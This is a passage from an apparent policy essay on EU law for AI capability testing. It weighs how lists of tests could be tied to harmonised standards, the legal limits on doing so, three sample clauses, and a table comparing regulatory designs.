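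Regulators don't always make their rules more specific as they learn more. Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and which the industry considered too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulators moved towards principles. But they initially knew more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, which gives them more reason to begin with principles, but they are also less able to tell when a company has misapplied them.

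### What EU law allows

Most of these designs let a test change after legislators or a committee have approved the main text. In the EU, this raises the question of whether a changing list can confer the presumption of conformity.

If a cited standard gives a dated reference to a list, each new version of the list requires a new edition of the standard and a new citation, which removes most of the time saved by using a list. An undated reference avoids this, and assessors of construction products already apply the current version in such cases. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because construction products have their own regulation. An undated reference also lets the content of a cited standard change without a fresh check by the Commission. The Court's ruling in *James Elliott Construction* relied partly on the Commission's control over standards, so a list outside that control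 would be open to challenge.

It also matters legally who keeps the list. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how far EU institutions can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to standards, but a research group that could change a legal threshold on its own would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. It would be much safer, though slower, for CEN and CENELEC to keep the list and the Commission to approve each update. The Commission could also put the list in common specifications, which it can amend itself.

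A 2022 judgment on cigarettes shows that EU law can bind companies to test methods that aren't published in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers must measure tar and nicotine with named ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that these methods understate what smokers inhale, because the smoking machines leave open tiny ventilation holes in the filter that smokers partly cover with their fingers and lips. The Court held that the methods could bind companies, which can obtain the official text through the standards bodies, but not the general public, because the EU hadn't published them. Companies would therefore probably have to follow an updated list of tests if they could obtain it, but the reasoning gives little support to a compulsory list that they couldn't see.

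If a listed test turns out to be bad, there is no good answer to who is responsible for it. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* finds that the EU is not directly liable for the standards themselves, but can be liable for how the Commission requests a standard, assesses it or publishes its reference. A company harmed by a bad test would have to show that the Commission acted wrongly at one of those steps. The developer remains responsible for its model because the presumption can be rebutted.

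Companies can rely on a changing list only if they know which version applies to them. The simplest solution is to fix the version at a stated time before release and give a changeover period for each update. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. Authorities can use this process to stop companies from relying on a saturated test, though not quickly.

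None of this yet affects general-purpose models, because they have no harmonised standard to attach a list to. The AI Office could already publish a list of tests as guidance alongside the Code of Practice. Following the list would not give a provider a presumption of conformity, but a signatory that skipped a listed test would be expected to explain why.

### One clause in three versions

The clause "The provider shall run test X and score below Y" fixes the test, the threshold and the person who runs it. The three versions below, in invented wording, each loosen a different part. The first uses a separate list:

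> The model shall score below the listed limit on each test in the Register. The version of the Register in force 60 days before release applies.

The threshold has to move into the Register along with the test, because otherwise the committee would have to reopen the standard whenever the test changed. The clause doesn't specify who does the testing, so it also satisfies the neutrality principle in the ISO/IEC Directives.

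The second version allows an equivalent:

> The model's score on test X shall be below Y. The provider may use another method if, before testing the model, it has shown the authority that this method detects the same capability at least as reliably.

The words "before testing the model" stop a developer from running both methods and submitting the better result. The authority would also need to set a limit for the alternative method, because Y would no longer apply.

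The third version gives the choice to an assessor:

> An independent assessor appointed by the authority shall test the model for capability Z before release, using tests that the assessor selects and does not disclose in advance. The provider shall not release the model unless the assessor finds the capability below level Y.

Here the threshold Y can't be a score, because nobody knows in advance which test will be used. It has to describe a level of ability, such as "enough to raise substantially the share of novices who can complete the laboratory work". The assessor has to judge whether the results reach that level, and the developer will want a right of appeal. Because this version assigns the testing to one party, it belongs in a law or a contract, not in an ISO or IEC standard.

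### How the designs compare

The scores in the table are judgements, and they assume that whoever keeps the list or runs the tests has enough staff. "Durability" means how well the duty keeps up as models improve. "Fairness" covers both competing companies and small firms.

| Design | Durability | Fairness | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard with a separate list | Good: the keeper can replace a test without a new standard | Fair: every company faces the same tests, but much depends on the keeper | Good: anyone can compare results with the list | Poor: companies see every test in advance |
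| Named test "or equivalent" | Fair: better tests can come in, but the old name stays | Good: nobody depends on one owner, though proof costs small firms more | Fair: easy for the named test, hard for a substitute | Fair: prior approval limits the choice, but equivalence is hard to prove |
| General standard with sector thresholds | Fair: methods last, but thresholds take years to revise | Good: limits suit the use | Good: once the sector document exists | Fair: limits are precise, but averages can hide failures |
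| Repository of tests | Fair: new methods appear quickly, but stay optional until an update | Good: any provider can propose a method | Poor: each provider can use different tests | Poor: a provider can pick the easiest test |
| Published timetable | Good: if revisions come faster than tests expire | Good: everyone gets the same notice | Good: the protocol and year are public | Fair: companies can prepare, but only until the next revision |
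| Outsider picks the test | Good: the tests can change for every model | Fair: rivals may face different tests | Fair: the public has to trust the assessor's report | Good: if the company doesn't control the subject or see the tests |
| Principles first, rules later | Fair: the principle lasts, but the rule may come late | Fair: early vagueness favours companies with large legal teams | Poor: until the regulator names a test | Poor: until then, the developer picks its own |
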